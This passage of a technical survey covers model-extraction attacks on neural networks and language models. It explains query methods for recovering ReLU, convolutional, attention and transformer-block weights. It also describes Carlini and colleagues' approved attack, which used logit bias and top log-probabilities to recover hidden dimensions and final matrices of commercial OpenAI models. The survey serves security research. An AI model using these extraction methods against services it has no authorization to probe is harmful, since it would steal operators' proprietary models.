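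If a layer has several persistent neurons, an attacker can learn only a combination of their weight vectors from each boundary in the next layer. The attacker collects as many independent combinations as there are persistent neurons and uses them in place of the individual weight vectors. This works just as well as long as all the persistent neurons stay active. Ito and colleagues tested the method on MNIST networks whose fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons, at widths of 64, 128 and 256. Three or four dual points were enough to check whether a set belonged to a single neuron in the next layer. Each time, the method found the right number of persistent neurons and recovered the space spanned by their weight vectors to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

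With n persistent and m dead neurons, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. If there are 100 such neurons and ε is 10⁻⁹, the copy is wrong on at most one input in ten million. This assumes that the attacker recovers everything else without error. Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and the original one as entirely theoretical, because in practice rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

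The evidence in their paper suggests that hard-label extraction is not polynomial, at least for very deep networks, if the copy must be correct on every input. If the copy may be wrong on inputs where a persistent or dead neuron leaves its usual state, the attacker no longer has to find inputs that switch those neurons.

### Complete attacks from labels alone

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) greatly sped up the matching step that Carlini and colleagues left out of their timings. At a dual point, the decision boundary has a different normal vector on each side, because the neuron contributes on only one side. The plane spanned by the two normals therefore contains the neuron's weight vector. Two dual points of the same neuron give two planes that share this vector, so their four normals span only three dimensions.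 Checking four vectors is much faster than the original test, which compares about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs. A second method estimates a weight vector from each dual point separately and checks whether two estimates are nearly parallel. It matched 2,000 dual points in about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the original test.

On an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, they recovered the signatures of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third, using only labels. The second layer took 4.2 hours and about 1.8 billion queries. They estimate that the original matching test would have taken two months.

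In their September paper, Ito, Miura and Todo removed the other bottleneck, the long walks along the decision boundary to find signs. Their method needs no further queries because it reuses the normals the attacker has already measured. On the active side, the normal includes a contribution from the neuron's own weight vector, so it tends to align more closely with that vector, in the same or the opposite direction. In the earlier example, the third neuron's weight vector is (1, 2). At the bend (0, 2), its cosine similarity with the normal is 0.45 on the inactive side and 0.60 on the active side. At (4, 0), the values are 0.45 and 0.87.

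In deep layers, the earlier layers distort these angles, so the full method corrects for this and combines many dual points. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it found 506 of 510 signs from 50 dual points per neuron, while walking along the boundary found 337 from the same points.

They then ran the complete attack on four trained networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer.

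| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement with the victim's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

Ito and colleagues describe their attack as the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone. It recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. They found no persistent neurons, but still used cross-layer extraction to recover individual weights that a neuron's own dual points would not reveal.

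The agreement figures come from Gaussian noise, so they don't show how well the copies would classify digits or clothes. The attack also needs many queries for such small networks. Each network has about 14,000 parameters, and the attack on the six-layer networks used about 7.5 million queries per parameter. Nearly all the queries were used to find dual points, each of which took around 270,000. The researchers collected 20,000 dual points for four hidden layers and 400,000 for six. The earlier paper predicts an increase with depth, but two depths are too few to establish a growth rate.

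### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network, often used for images, applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at many positions in the image. Pooling then replaces each small block of results with its average or maximum. Sun and colleagues had already used labels to extract networks with average pooling. Maximum pooling is harder because the network's slope can also change when two results in a block tie for the maximum.

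Chen, Tang and colleagues handle both kinds of change. Every position uses the same kernel, so they can combine dual points from different positions and need fewer of them. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network, in 12.7 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. The largest parameter error was about 10⁻¹¹.

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the recovered weight vectors reveal the architecture. A convolutional neuron reads only a small patch of the image, so its weight vector is zero outside that patch. The size of the non-zero square gives the kernel size, and the distance between the squares of neighbouring neurons gives the stride. The number of different sets of non-zero values gives the number of kernels,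 and vectors that combine two overlapping squares indicate maximum pooling.

Exact outputs and labels lead to the same weight vectors, so the method works with either. Liu and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, using only a few more queries than the attack on the weights needed.

### Where the hardness comes from

Hiding the scores makes extraction harder, but not exponentially harder. An attacker who could calculate a slope from a few exact outputs now needs a series of binary searches, but each additional bit of precision adds only one query to each search. The exponential growth that Ito and colleagues observed comes instead from persistent neurons, which they expect to cause the same errors for attackers who see exact outputs.

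The answers an attacker gets while a persistent neuron stays active contain no information about where the neuron would switch off. This obstacle involves no secret key, and unlimited computing power would not overcome it, as with the worst-case networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs.

This kind of hardness doesn't protect much, though. A copy made by cross-layer extraction can go wrong only where a persistent or dead neuron leaves its usual state, whereas an efficient copy of a cipher network does little better than guessing on nearly all inputs. An attacker who only wants a working copy would hardly notice such rare errors. They matter more to an attacker who wants to find inputs that fool the original, because those unusual inputs might switch a neuron that random ones do not. A neuron that never switches on the attacker's Gaussian noise might also switch regularly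 on photographs, and then the copy could fail on the inputs that customers send. An attacker who has some photographs could start the search for dual points from those instead.

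## Transformers and deployed language models

Language models are transformers, which combine feed-forward layers with attention, a mechanism for drawing on several parts of a text at once. Attacks built for ReLU networks do not cover attention, but attention on its own is easier to extract than a layer of ReLUs.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of d numbers. An attention head then takes a weighted average of the tokens. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, study a head with a single number as its output:

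f(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ αᵢ⟨xᵢ, v⟩, where αᵢ = exp(xᵢᵀWx_N) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼᵀWx_N).

The formula for the weights αᵢ is called softmax. The d × d matrix W determines how much weight each token gets when the last token is x_N, and the vector v determines what information the head takes from the tokens. Real transformers store W as two smaller matrices, but the output depends only on their product.

### Reading a head with two tokens

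If the attacker sends a single token x, that token gets all the attention weight and the output is ⟨x, v⟩. Querying the d unit vectors e₁, …, e_d one at a time therefore reveals v.

To find W, the attacker sends two tokens, u + eⱼ followed by eⱼ. Their scores differ by uᵀWeⱼ, and with only two tokens softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The first token's weight is α = σ(uᵀWeⱼ), and the output is

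vⱼ + α⟨u, v⟩.

The attacker already knows v, so this gives α. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so the attacker can invert it to get uᵀWeⱼ = log(α/(1 − α)). If u is the unit vector eᵢ, this is the entry of W in row i and column j.

Suppose d = 2 and single-token queries have shown that v = (2, 1). The attacker sends (1, 1) followed by (0, 1), and the output is 2.5. Since 1 + 2α = 2.5, the weight α is 0.75, and the entry of W in row 1, column 2 is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. If vᵢ were zero, the attacker would add another unit vector to u so that ⟨u, v⟩ was not zero. Extracting the whole head takes d + d² queries. The method fails only if v is zero, in which case the head always returns zero and W has no effect.

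Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that a ReLU network with one hidden layer is much harder to learn than an attention head, although both consist of one matrix, one vector and one nonlinear function. ReLUs can cancel everywhere except on a narrow bump, which queries can miss. When an attention head compares two tokens, any change in the score changes their weights, so every query is informative.

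In practice, W usually has low rank. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention heads of dimension 128 in models of width 4,096, where W has rank at most 128. The attacker can then query random pairs a + b and b, each yielding aᵀWb, and look for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the results. A standard convex program finds it from a number of queries proportional to 128 × 4,096, or about 500,000, instead of 17 million.

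The attack tolerates small errors in the outputs. Inverting the sigmoid is unstable when α is close to 0 or 1, so the attacker shrinks the tokens to keep every score difference between −½ and ½, where α lies between 0.38 and 0.62. The tolerable error then shrinks only polynomially with d, whereas the LLL attack on the cosine neuron needs thousands of correct digits. Bhattamishra and colleagues also show how to approximate the weights when the attacker learns only whether the output is positive. The output changes sign once as the attacker rescales the tokens, and binary search finds where. This version needs stronger assumptions about v.

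### Several heads at once

A transformer layer adds the outputs of several attention heads. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the weights of a layer with several heads are not identifiable in general. If two heads have the same W, they assign the same attention weights to the tokens, so the output depends only on the sum of their vectors v. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (−1, 2) have the same effect as (1, 1) and (1, 1), because both pairs sum to (2, 2).

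Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, prove that this ambiguity is the only one. Once the attacker merges heads with equal W and drops any whose vectors sum to zero, the outputs on sequences of three tokens determine the remaining parameters. The attacker loses nothing by merging heads, because the merged model gives the same output on every input.

The harder problem is that the attacker sees only the sum of the heads. Kim and Kim separate them by repeating a token. They send q + u once, followed by m copies of q, and subtract the output for q alone. The result is

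R(m) = Σ cₕrₕ/(m + rₕ), with rₕ = exp(uᵀWₕq) and cₕ = ⟨u, vₕ⟩,

where the sum runs over the heads. Suppose there are two heads and the answers for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1.75, 1.267, 1 and 0.829. The only function of the right form that fits is

R(m) = 2/(m + 1) + 3/(m + 3).

So one head has r = 1 and c = 2, and the other has r = 3 and c = 1. Their scores are the natural logarithms of r, 0 and 1.10. With H heads, 2H values of m are enough.

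These numbers come without labels, so the attacker doesn't know which scores for u and another vector u′ belong to the same head. The attacker can match them by also querying u + u′, because a head's score for u + u′ is the sum of its scores for u and u′, and mismatched pairs give the wrong sums. The complete algorithm uses exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. For 8 heads and d = 64, that is 131,057 queries for about 33,000 parameters. Kim and Kim contrast this with a 2025 algorithm by Chen and Li, which learns to predict the outputs from random examples in time (dN)^O(H³), where N is the length of the sequence.

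The guarantee assumes exact outputs. If two heads have nearly equal values of r, a tiny change in the outputs can greatly change the solution. Kim and Kim construct a pair of heads to show that no single bound on this effect covers all models. Their implementation uses 180-digit arithmetic.

### A complete transformer block

In a transformer, attention feeds into a feed-forward network. If that network is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, Bhattamishra and colleagues can reduce the problem to extracting a single attention head by querying a sequence X and its negative −X and subtracting the outputs. Negating every token doesn't change the attention weights, because each score multiplies two tokens and the minus signs cancel, but it negates the vector that attention passes to the network. Since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, the subtraction removes the ReLUs.

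Modern transformer blocks also have normalisation and residual connections. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. If x_N is the last token, the block computes

z = x_N + Attention(normalised tokens), output = z + G(normalised z),

where G is the feed-forward network. The attacker never sees z, and each part of the output depends on weights that the attacker doesn't yet know. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, extract the whole block in four stages.

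1. They find the combined effect of all the heads. If the last token is the zero vector, every score is zero and each head takes a plain average. Changing how many of the other tokens are zero scales the attention output by a known factor t. For large t, normalisation keeps the input of G almost constant, so the part of the block's output that grows in proportion to t comes from the heads.
2. They recover G from single-token queries. A lone token gets all the weight in every head, so the combined effect from stage 1 is enough to calculate z. Subtracting z from the block's output gives the output of G at a known input. They fit a network twice as wide as G to many such pairs, merge neurons that share a boundary, and keep as many as G has.
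3. They separate the heads. Knowing G, they query X and −X and solve for z, which reveals the attention output for any sequence. They start from a sequence of identical tokens, where z is easy to calculate, and move gradually towards the sequence they want. As the last token varies, the slope of each head's contribution grows or shrinks by its own factor but keeps its direction, and a joint eigenvector calculation picks out those directions. Two-token queries then supply the remaining weights.
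4. They adjust all the weights together until the copy matches recorded outputs of the complete block.

Stage 2 also works when G is a SwiGLU network, which many language models use as a smooth alternative to ReLU networks. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies a gate, which depends on ⟨w, a⟩, by a second inner product ⟨w, b⟩. It has no critical points, so the method uses second derivatives instead. Zheng and colleagues first use opposite inputs to remove a quadratic part of G. The second derivatives at every input are then combinations of the same few matrices, two for each neuron. One of the two is aaᵀ, which has rank one, so searching the combinations for rank-one matrices finds the gate directions. Shi and Fu developed this method earlier, in 2026, for standalone SwiGLU networks.

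The attack requires broad access. The attacker knows the architecture and can submit any sequence of real-valued vectors up to a size limit. The block has no positional encoding, the usual way to represent each token's position in a transformer. Each query returns only the block's output at the last token, a vector of d numbers.

The largest SwiGLU block had 1,049,088 parameters, 8 heads and d = 256. Extracting it took 268,088 queries in most number formats, or 0.26 per parameter. The ReLU block of the same width had 788,224 parameters and took 0.47 queries per parameter. Extraction can take fewer than one query per parameter because each answer contains 256 numbers.

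Zheng and colleagues ran the victim model in four number formats: double precision (FP64), single precision (FP32), and two 16-bit formats common in machine learning (FP16 and BF16). The relative errors for the largest ReLU block were as follows.

| Format | Rounding error of one number | Worst neuron in G | Worst head | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
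| FP32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BF16 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻² | 7 × 10⁻³ |

In the 16-bit formats, the copy's output error is less than twice the rounding error of a single number, so the copy is about as accurate as the victim's arithmetic allows. Rounding errors hampered the attacks on deep ReLU networks even with 64-bit outputs. Zheng and colleagues avoid steps so small that rounding would obscure their effect, and stage 4 corrects errors left by the earlier stages. All 72 of their runs succeeded, and the output error never exceeded 0.82%, even in BF16.

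The attacked models all had random weights, however. Training might produce heads that are nearly identical or neurons that rarely switch, and either would make the equations harder to solve. The attack also covers only one block, while LLaMA 7B, an open language model from 2023, has 32 blocks of about 200 million weights each.

Zheng and colleagues describe a concurrent attack by Lin and five co-authors, from November 2026, that extracts several layers at once. The attack includes the positional encodings that many language models use and separates the layers by changing the scale of the inputs. But the attacker sees the final vector at every position, not just the last, and the experiments used small artificial models and 128-bit arithmetic.

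### What a real service accepts and returns

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gave five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks did not work on commercial language models. The models accept only tokens, use activations other than ReLU, contain attention and normalisation, are far larger than any network extracted before, and return outputs of limited precision. The attack by Zheng and colleagues deals with the activations, the architecture and the precision, at least for one block. The size of the models and the restriction to tokens remain obstacles.

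The restriction to tokens rules out almost every query described so far. A customer sends text, and the service looks up each token in a table of perhaps 100,000 secret vectors. The customer can't send the zero vector, the negative of a token's vector, or a token's vector shifted slightly in a chosen direction. The service also returns text or probabilities, not the vector at the last position.

Carlini and colleagues got around this by starting at the last layer instead. In a language model, this layer multiplies a hidden vector g of h numbers by a matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary. (This W is unrelated to the one in the attention formula.) The product is a vector of logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In LLaMA 7B, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and h is 4,096.

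Suppose a model has three tokens and h = 2, and its matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If g = (a, b), the logits are a, b and a + b. The third logit is the sum of the first two for every prompt, so all the logit vectors lie in the same plane. An attacker who sees enough of them can tell that the hidden dimension is 2 without knowing anything about the rest of the network.

To find h in a real model, the attacker collects logit vectors for more than h random prompts and computes the singular values of the resulting matrix, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction. Exactly h singular values would be non-zero without rounding errors. Rounding makes the others slightly non-zero too, so the attacker looks for the largest drop between consecutive values. This gave h to within 1 on five of the six open models that Carlini and colleagues tested. On the sixth,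 the smallest version of GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

The same calculation gives W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, since rotating the hidden vectors and undoing the rotation in W leaves every logit unchanged. Carlini and colleagues show that normalisation in principle narrows the ambiguity to a rotation, because it places the hidden vectors on a sphere and hence the logits on an ellipsoid. But they had an efficient algorithm only for recovering W up to an unknown h × h matrix.

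Commercial interfaces did not return every logit, but some returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers encourage or ban tokens by adding a bias to their logits. A large bias pushes any token into the top five. Within one answer, every log-probability differs from its biased logit by the same constant, so subtracting the known biases gives the differences between the original logits. Repeating this with other tokens builds up a complete logit vector.

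For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of ada and babbage, two of OpenAI's smaller models, and showed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $200, they found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated that extracting its final matrix would cost under $2,000, but did not do it. OpenAI approved the experiment and helped confirm the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterward. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

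These were the first weights anyone had extracted from a commercial language model through its public interface, but they were a small part of the total. In LLaMA 7B, for example, the final matrix contains about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model.

### Below the last layer

An attacker who has the final matrix can convert logits into hidden vectors, up to the unknown transformation. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that repeating the attack one layer down fails because the outputs do not determine the weights underneath, so a better technique would not help.

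The argument uses a small artificial model. Its hidden vectors have 64 coordinates, but the inputs to the layer below the last occupy only 8 dimensions. That layer has 32 neurons with 64 incoming weights each, which gives 2,048 degrees of freedom. Changing how a neuron responds to the other 56 dimensions has no effect, because the inputs never vary in them. No attacker can therefore recover 32 × 56 = 1,792 of the degrees of freedom, or 87.5%. The number of neurons is also ambiguous, because adding two that cancel each other does not change the model's output.

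This is a good reason not to expect an attacker to recover the original weights, but a functionally equivalent copy doesn't require them, because any choice of the undetermined weights gives the same outputs. Khilar also considers only the set of hidden vectors that the model can produce, while a real attacker knows which prompt produced which vector. The paper leaves open whether there is a general impossibility theorem for realistic architectures.

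The attack by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the choice of inputs matters more than the number of layers. It recovers everything in a block from the block's final output vector, but only because the attacker can send in vectors that make all of the block's weights affect that output. A customer who can send only tokens has less control over what reaches the lower layers.

### Low-rank language models

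An attacker who cannot extract the weights might still copy the model's behaviour, and there are theoretical guarantees for this even when the inputs are tokens. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. For each point at which a text can be split, they arrange the probabilities in a table with a column for each possible beginning and a row for each possible continuation. The model has rank S if every one of these tables has rank at most S. In that case, S numbers are enough to summarise everything about the beginning that matters for the continuation.

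Even very simple models of this kind are hard to learn from samples. Suppose a model outputs 100 random bits, then the parity of a secret subset of them, flipped with probability 1/4. To continue a text, the model only has to track the running parity of the secret subset, so its rank is at most 2. But learning to predict the last bit from random samples is the noisy parity problem again, which is probably infeasible.

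Liu and Moitra instead allow conditional queries, in which the attacker supplies the beginning of a text and the model writes a random continuation. Text-generation services offer similar access. In the parity example, the attacker can now choose the first 100 bits and recover the secret subset despite the errors by repeating queries and taking a majority vote.

Their algorithm works for every low-rank model. At each length, it looks for at most S beginnings whose continuations can be combined to describe those of any other beginning. To generate text, the copy tracks the combination that describes the text so far and updates it after each token. Errors in these updates could grow exponentially with the length of the text, so the copy corrects the combination at every step by solving a convex optimisation problem. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the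 vocabulary size, the length of the text and the inverse of the desired error. The algorithm outputs a program that generates nearly the same distribution of texts as the original model, but it does not recover the weights.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, use a condition that fits real models better. Their table contains logits instead of probabilities, with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Their attacker can submit any text and see the logits of every possible next token. If the table is close enough to one of low rank, a polynomial-time algorithm produces a good copy of the model. Noisy parity again has rank 2, so samples alone would not be enough.

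Golowich and colleagues tested the condition on OLMo2-1b, an open language model with about a billion parameters, using 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations. The average error of the best rank-d approximation fell roughly as d^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. The theorem requires the error to fall much faster, as a large power of 1/d, so it does not yet apply to this model, a gap they acknowledge. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a model of rank 4,000 from TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The learned model produced readable but odd sentences, such as one in which a baby bear "was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

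Some condition of this kind is necessary. A transformer can collect a string of tokens into one vector and pass it through ReLU layers, so it can compute a pseudorandom function of a prompt and use the result to choose the next token. Because the service accepts only tokens, the construction doesn't need a lift to protect it from real-valued inputs. Such a model can't have low logit rank. If it did, an attacker could query a modest number of beginnings and continuations, arrange the logits in a square table and find that its determinant was zero. For a random function the determinant would almost never be zero, so the attacker could distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one. Cryptography therefore makes some language models infeasible to copy from chosen prompts, and the guarantees of Golowich and colleagues apply only to models with much more regular behaviour.

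People who copy commercial models usually forgo guarantees and train a new model on the original's answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from recovering parameters, which it calls impractical for complete models with billions of parameters. The operators of the distillation campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 also collected outputs to train other models and did not obtain the weights.

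## Do trained networks belong to the hard class?

A cipher network is hard to copy because its designer builds a random key into the weights. An ordinary model gets its weights from a training algorithm run on data, which suggests a limit on how hard it can be to copy. Suppose a company trains a network f by running a public algorithm on m examples from some distribution. An attacker who can draw m examples from the same distribution can run the same algorithm to train a network g. Because g comes from the same random process as f, it performs the task just as well on average, and the attacker can train it without querying f.

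The failed attempts to train networks to perform AES fit this argument. A network that performs well after training must have learned something feasible to learn from its data. But the attacker may not have that data, and another network that performs the task equally well may compute a different function.

### Private data and computing power

An artificial example shows how much the argument depends on the data. Half of the training inputs each contain one bit of a 128-bit cipher key, along with its position, and have the label 0. Each of the other inputs is a message, and its label is one bit of that message's encryption under the key. A learner can read the whole key from a few thousand examples and then predict every label, and so can an attacker with similar data. But an attacker who can only query the trained model with strings of bits sees either 0 or the output of a cipher, so copying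 the model is infeasible even though an efficient algorithm found it from data.

Real data rarely contain a key, but private data can still give a model an advantage that is hard to copy. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion private Instagram images. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the correct class was among its top five guesses for 97.2% of images. The attacker had only ImageNet's 1.3 million public training images. A network trained on these with their original labels reached a top-five accuracy of 93.7%. Using the victim's outputs as labels raised this to 94.3%, which closed about a sixth of the gap. (The victim and the copy had different architectures, so the private images may not account for all of the rest.)

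An attacker who has the right images needs few queries. In another of their experiments, the attacker had all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images but none of the labels. The attacker queried the victim on 250 of them and trained a copy with a method that also learns from unlabelled images, reaching 88.0% accuracy. With 4,000 queries, the copy reached 93.3%, compared with 95.75% for the victim.

The training argument also treats any polynomial running time as feasible, as cryptographers do. But a model that can be reproduced in polynomial time can still be worth stealing, because the thief wants to avoid paying for training at all. Jagielski and colleagues cite a model with 340 million parameters that needed $61,000 of hardware per training run, and add that searching for a good architecture and training procedure often costs more than the final run.

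### Equal accuracy without the same function

Two classifiers that each have error rate e are both right, and therefore agree, on at least a fraction 1 − 2e of inputs. Rerunning the training therefore gives a classifier that agrees with the original on at least 98% of inputs if both are 99% accurate, but the guarantee falls to 40% if both are 70% accurate. There is no guarantee for inputs unlike the training data.

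Jagielski and colleagues measured how closely a copy can match the victim network when the attacker has almost every advantage. They trained a victim on Fashion-MNIST, used it to label a dataset, and trained copies on those labels. Some copies started from the victim's initial weights and processed the data in the same order, so only small irregularities in the graphics hardware's arithmetic could make a difference. They averaged agreement over ten runs of each kind.

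| Inputs | Same initial weights and data order | Both different |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Images altered to fool the victim | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Uniform random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

The victim's accuracy was about 90%, so agreement on test images was well above the guaranteed 80%. Agreement was much lower on the other two kinds of input, which matter most to an attacker who wants to study the victim's weaknesses. Knowing the initial weights and data order barely helped on test images.

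In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether copies fail to match the original network because they have too little data or are too small. Knowledge distillation trains a "student" network to match the output probabilities of a "teacher". Their student and teacher had the same architecture, a 20-layer convolutional network, so the student could have matched the teacher perfectly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the two networks made the same prediction for only 77% of test images. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference.

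More data did not solve the problem either. With a larger network and 50,000 extra synthetic images, test agreement stayed below 80%, and the student now failed to match the teacher even on some of its training images. Stanton and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. When they started the smaller student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher's final weights and 62.5% random weights, training gave almost perfect agreement. When the teacher's share of the mixture was 25%, training got stuck in a different solution.

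They also trained students to imitate a second, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the measured agreement therefore comes from both networks being right, which the training argument already predicts. That agreement is weak evidence that a student has copied its teacher.

Other studies also find that accuracy and fidelity do not always rise together. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), distillation made only some students more accurate, although agreement with the teacher was about the same for all four pairs of networks. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six attacks on language models. One of them, Model Leeching, produced copies with the lowest fidelity but nearly the best task accuracy, because it keeps only the final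 answer from each of the victim's responses.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, argue that even a high-fidelity copy is only one of many. They extracted classifiers trained on US census data, then made 5,000 variants of each copy by randomly switching off a few neurons. Depending on the dataset and settings, between 20% and 100% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one variant. These percentages overstate the disagreement because they grow with the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants differed from the original copy on a random 0.1% of people, over 99% of people would still get at least one conflicting prediction. The disagreement between the copy and a single variant is more informative. When predicting income, a variant with little loss of fidelity could disagree with the copy on 8% to 10% of people.

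None of these experiments shows that trained networks are cryptographically hard to copy. The census classifiers had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, and Chen, Klivans and Meka's algorithm can efficiently approximate any such network if the attacker can choose the inputs and read exact outputs. Direct attacks on small ReLU networks reached errors around 10⁻⁸ by measuring slopes. Training a copy on the target network's outputs doesn't measure slopes, so the copy's low fidelity reflects a limit of that method.

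### What gradient descent can find

Gradient descent with fine enough rounding can simulate any algorithm that learns from random examples. Emmanuel Abbe and four co-authors prove this in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* by recovering single training examples from averages over a batch. So although gradient descent mostly works with averages, it is not limited in general to functions that SQ learners can learn. If it were, trained networks could not be as hard as the networks in the SQ lower bounds.

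Suppose a batch contains four examples, each written as four bits with the label last: 0110, 1011, 1100 and 0010. One average gives the fraction of the batch that begins with 10, which is a quarter, so exactly one example does. Two more averages give the fraction that begins with 10 and has a 1 in third place, and the fraction that begins with 10 and has a 1 in fourth place. Both are a quarter, so the example is 1011. If several examples had begun with 10, the method would have added a bit to the prefix and tried again with a new batch.

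These averages are all multiples of a quarter, so small errors don't matter. For gradient descent with batches of b examples, the theorem requires rounding finer than 1/(8b). For batches of 256, that is about 0.0005, and single-precision arithmetic is easily that fine if the gradients are not tiny.

Abbe and colleagues show that gradient descent reduces to SQ learning when rounding is coarse enough, but ordinary training is far more precise than that. For 256 examples per batch, a million weights and 100,000 steps, the rounding would have to be about 0.3, taking an unspecified constant in the theorem to be 1.

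However, the networks in the proof are very unusual. Their structure and initial weights make each gradient step carry out part of the chosen algorithm, and nothing suggests that ordinary training does anything similar. The theorem shows only that a network trained by gradient descent need not be SQ-learnable, and that gradient descent on a suitably built network could find the key in the artificial example above.

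Even a training method that was limited to statistical queries could produce a network that SQ learners cannot learn. In the simplest case, training stops before the first step and leaves a random network. Das and colleagues proved that deep random networks of sign neurons are hard for SQ learners. The method needs no data to produce this network, but an attacker who does not know its random weights would have to learn them. The training argument does not apply here because it concerns how well a network performs its task, and an untrained network performs no task.

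### Random and perturbed weights

Learning theorists have tried to prove hardness for weights that look less artificial. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, consider functions of the form

h(x) = min(1, Σ max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩)),

with n inputs, about log² n neurons and no biases. The weights are random, drawn for example from a normal or uniform distribution. Daniely and Vardi prove that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks from random examples under every input distribution, even to within a squared error of 1/10. It follows that no property shared by at least 90% of such networks is enough to make them learnable. They prove the same for a simple kind of random convolutional network.

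The proof relies on an assumption about K-SAT formulas. A K-SAT formula is a list of constraints on n unknown bits. Each constraint specifies values for K of the bits and requires at least one of those bits to have its specified value. If there are many random constraints, no choice of bits satisfies them all. The assumption is that for any constant d, if K is large enough, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random formula with n^d constraints from a satisfiable one. The best algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite need roughly n^(K/2) constraints to do this.

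In this theorem, an adversary chooses the input distribution after seeing the weights. The weights are natural, but the inputs need not be. The theorem also covers only random examples, and an attacker with value queries can recover these networks as follows (this attack is not from the literature). If x is short enough, the sum stays below 1 and the cap has no effect. The attacker then sees an ordinary network with one hidden layer and can read each wᵢ, up to its sign, from a change of slope. To find the signs, the attacker calculates

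h(x) − h(−x) = ⟨Σ wᵢ, x⟩,

which reveals the sum of all the weight vectors. There are fewer neurons than inputs, so random weight vectors are almost always linearly independent, and only one choice of signs gives the right sum.

*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) keeps the inputs Gaussian and perturbs the weights instead. An adversary chooses the network's weights, and then independent Gaussian noise of size τ is added to each one. The learner's running time may grow polynomially in 1/τ. This approach, called smoothed analysis, rules out hard cases that depend on an exact coincidence among the weights. Awasthi and others showed in 2021 that this kind of noise makes efficient learning from Gaussian examples possible for networks with one hidden layer.

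Daniely and colleagues prove that networks with three layers of ReLUs, counting the one at the output, remain hard to learn from random examples when a little noise is added to their weights, provided that local pseudorandom generators exist. Daniely and Vardi used the same assumption for unperturbed weights. The networks tolerate noise much as digital circuits do. On nearly all Gaussian inputs, either every neuron that depends on the secret has a pre-activation of at most −1, or at least one has a pre-activation of 2 or more. The noise shifts each pre-activation by at most ½, so in the first case these neurons all still output exactly 0, and in the second the most active one still outputs at least 1.5.

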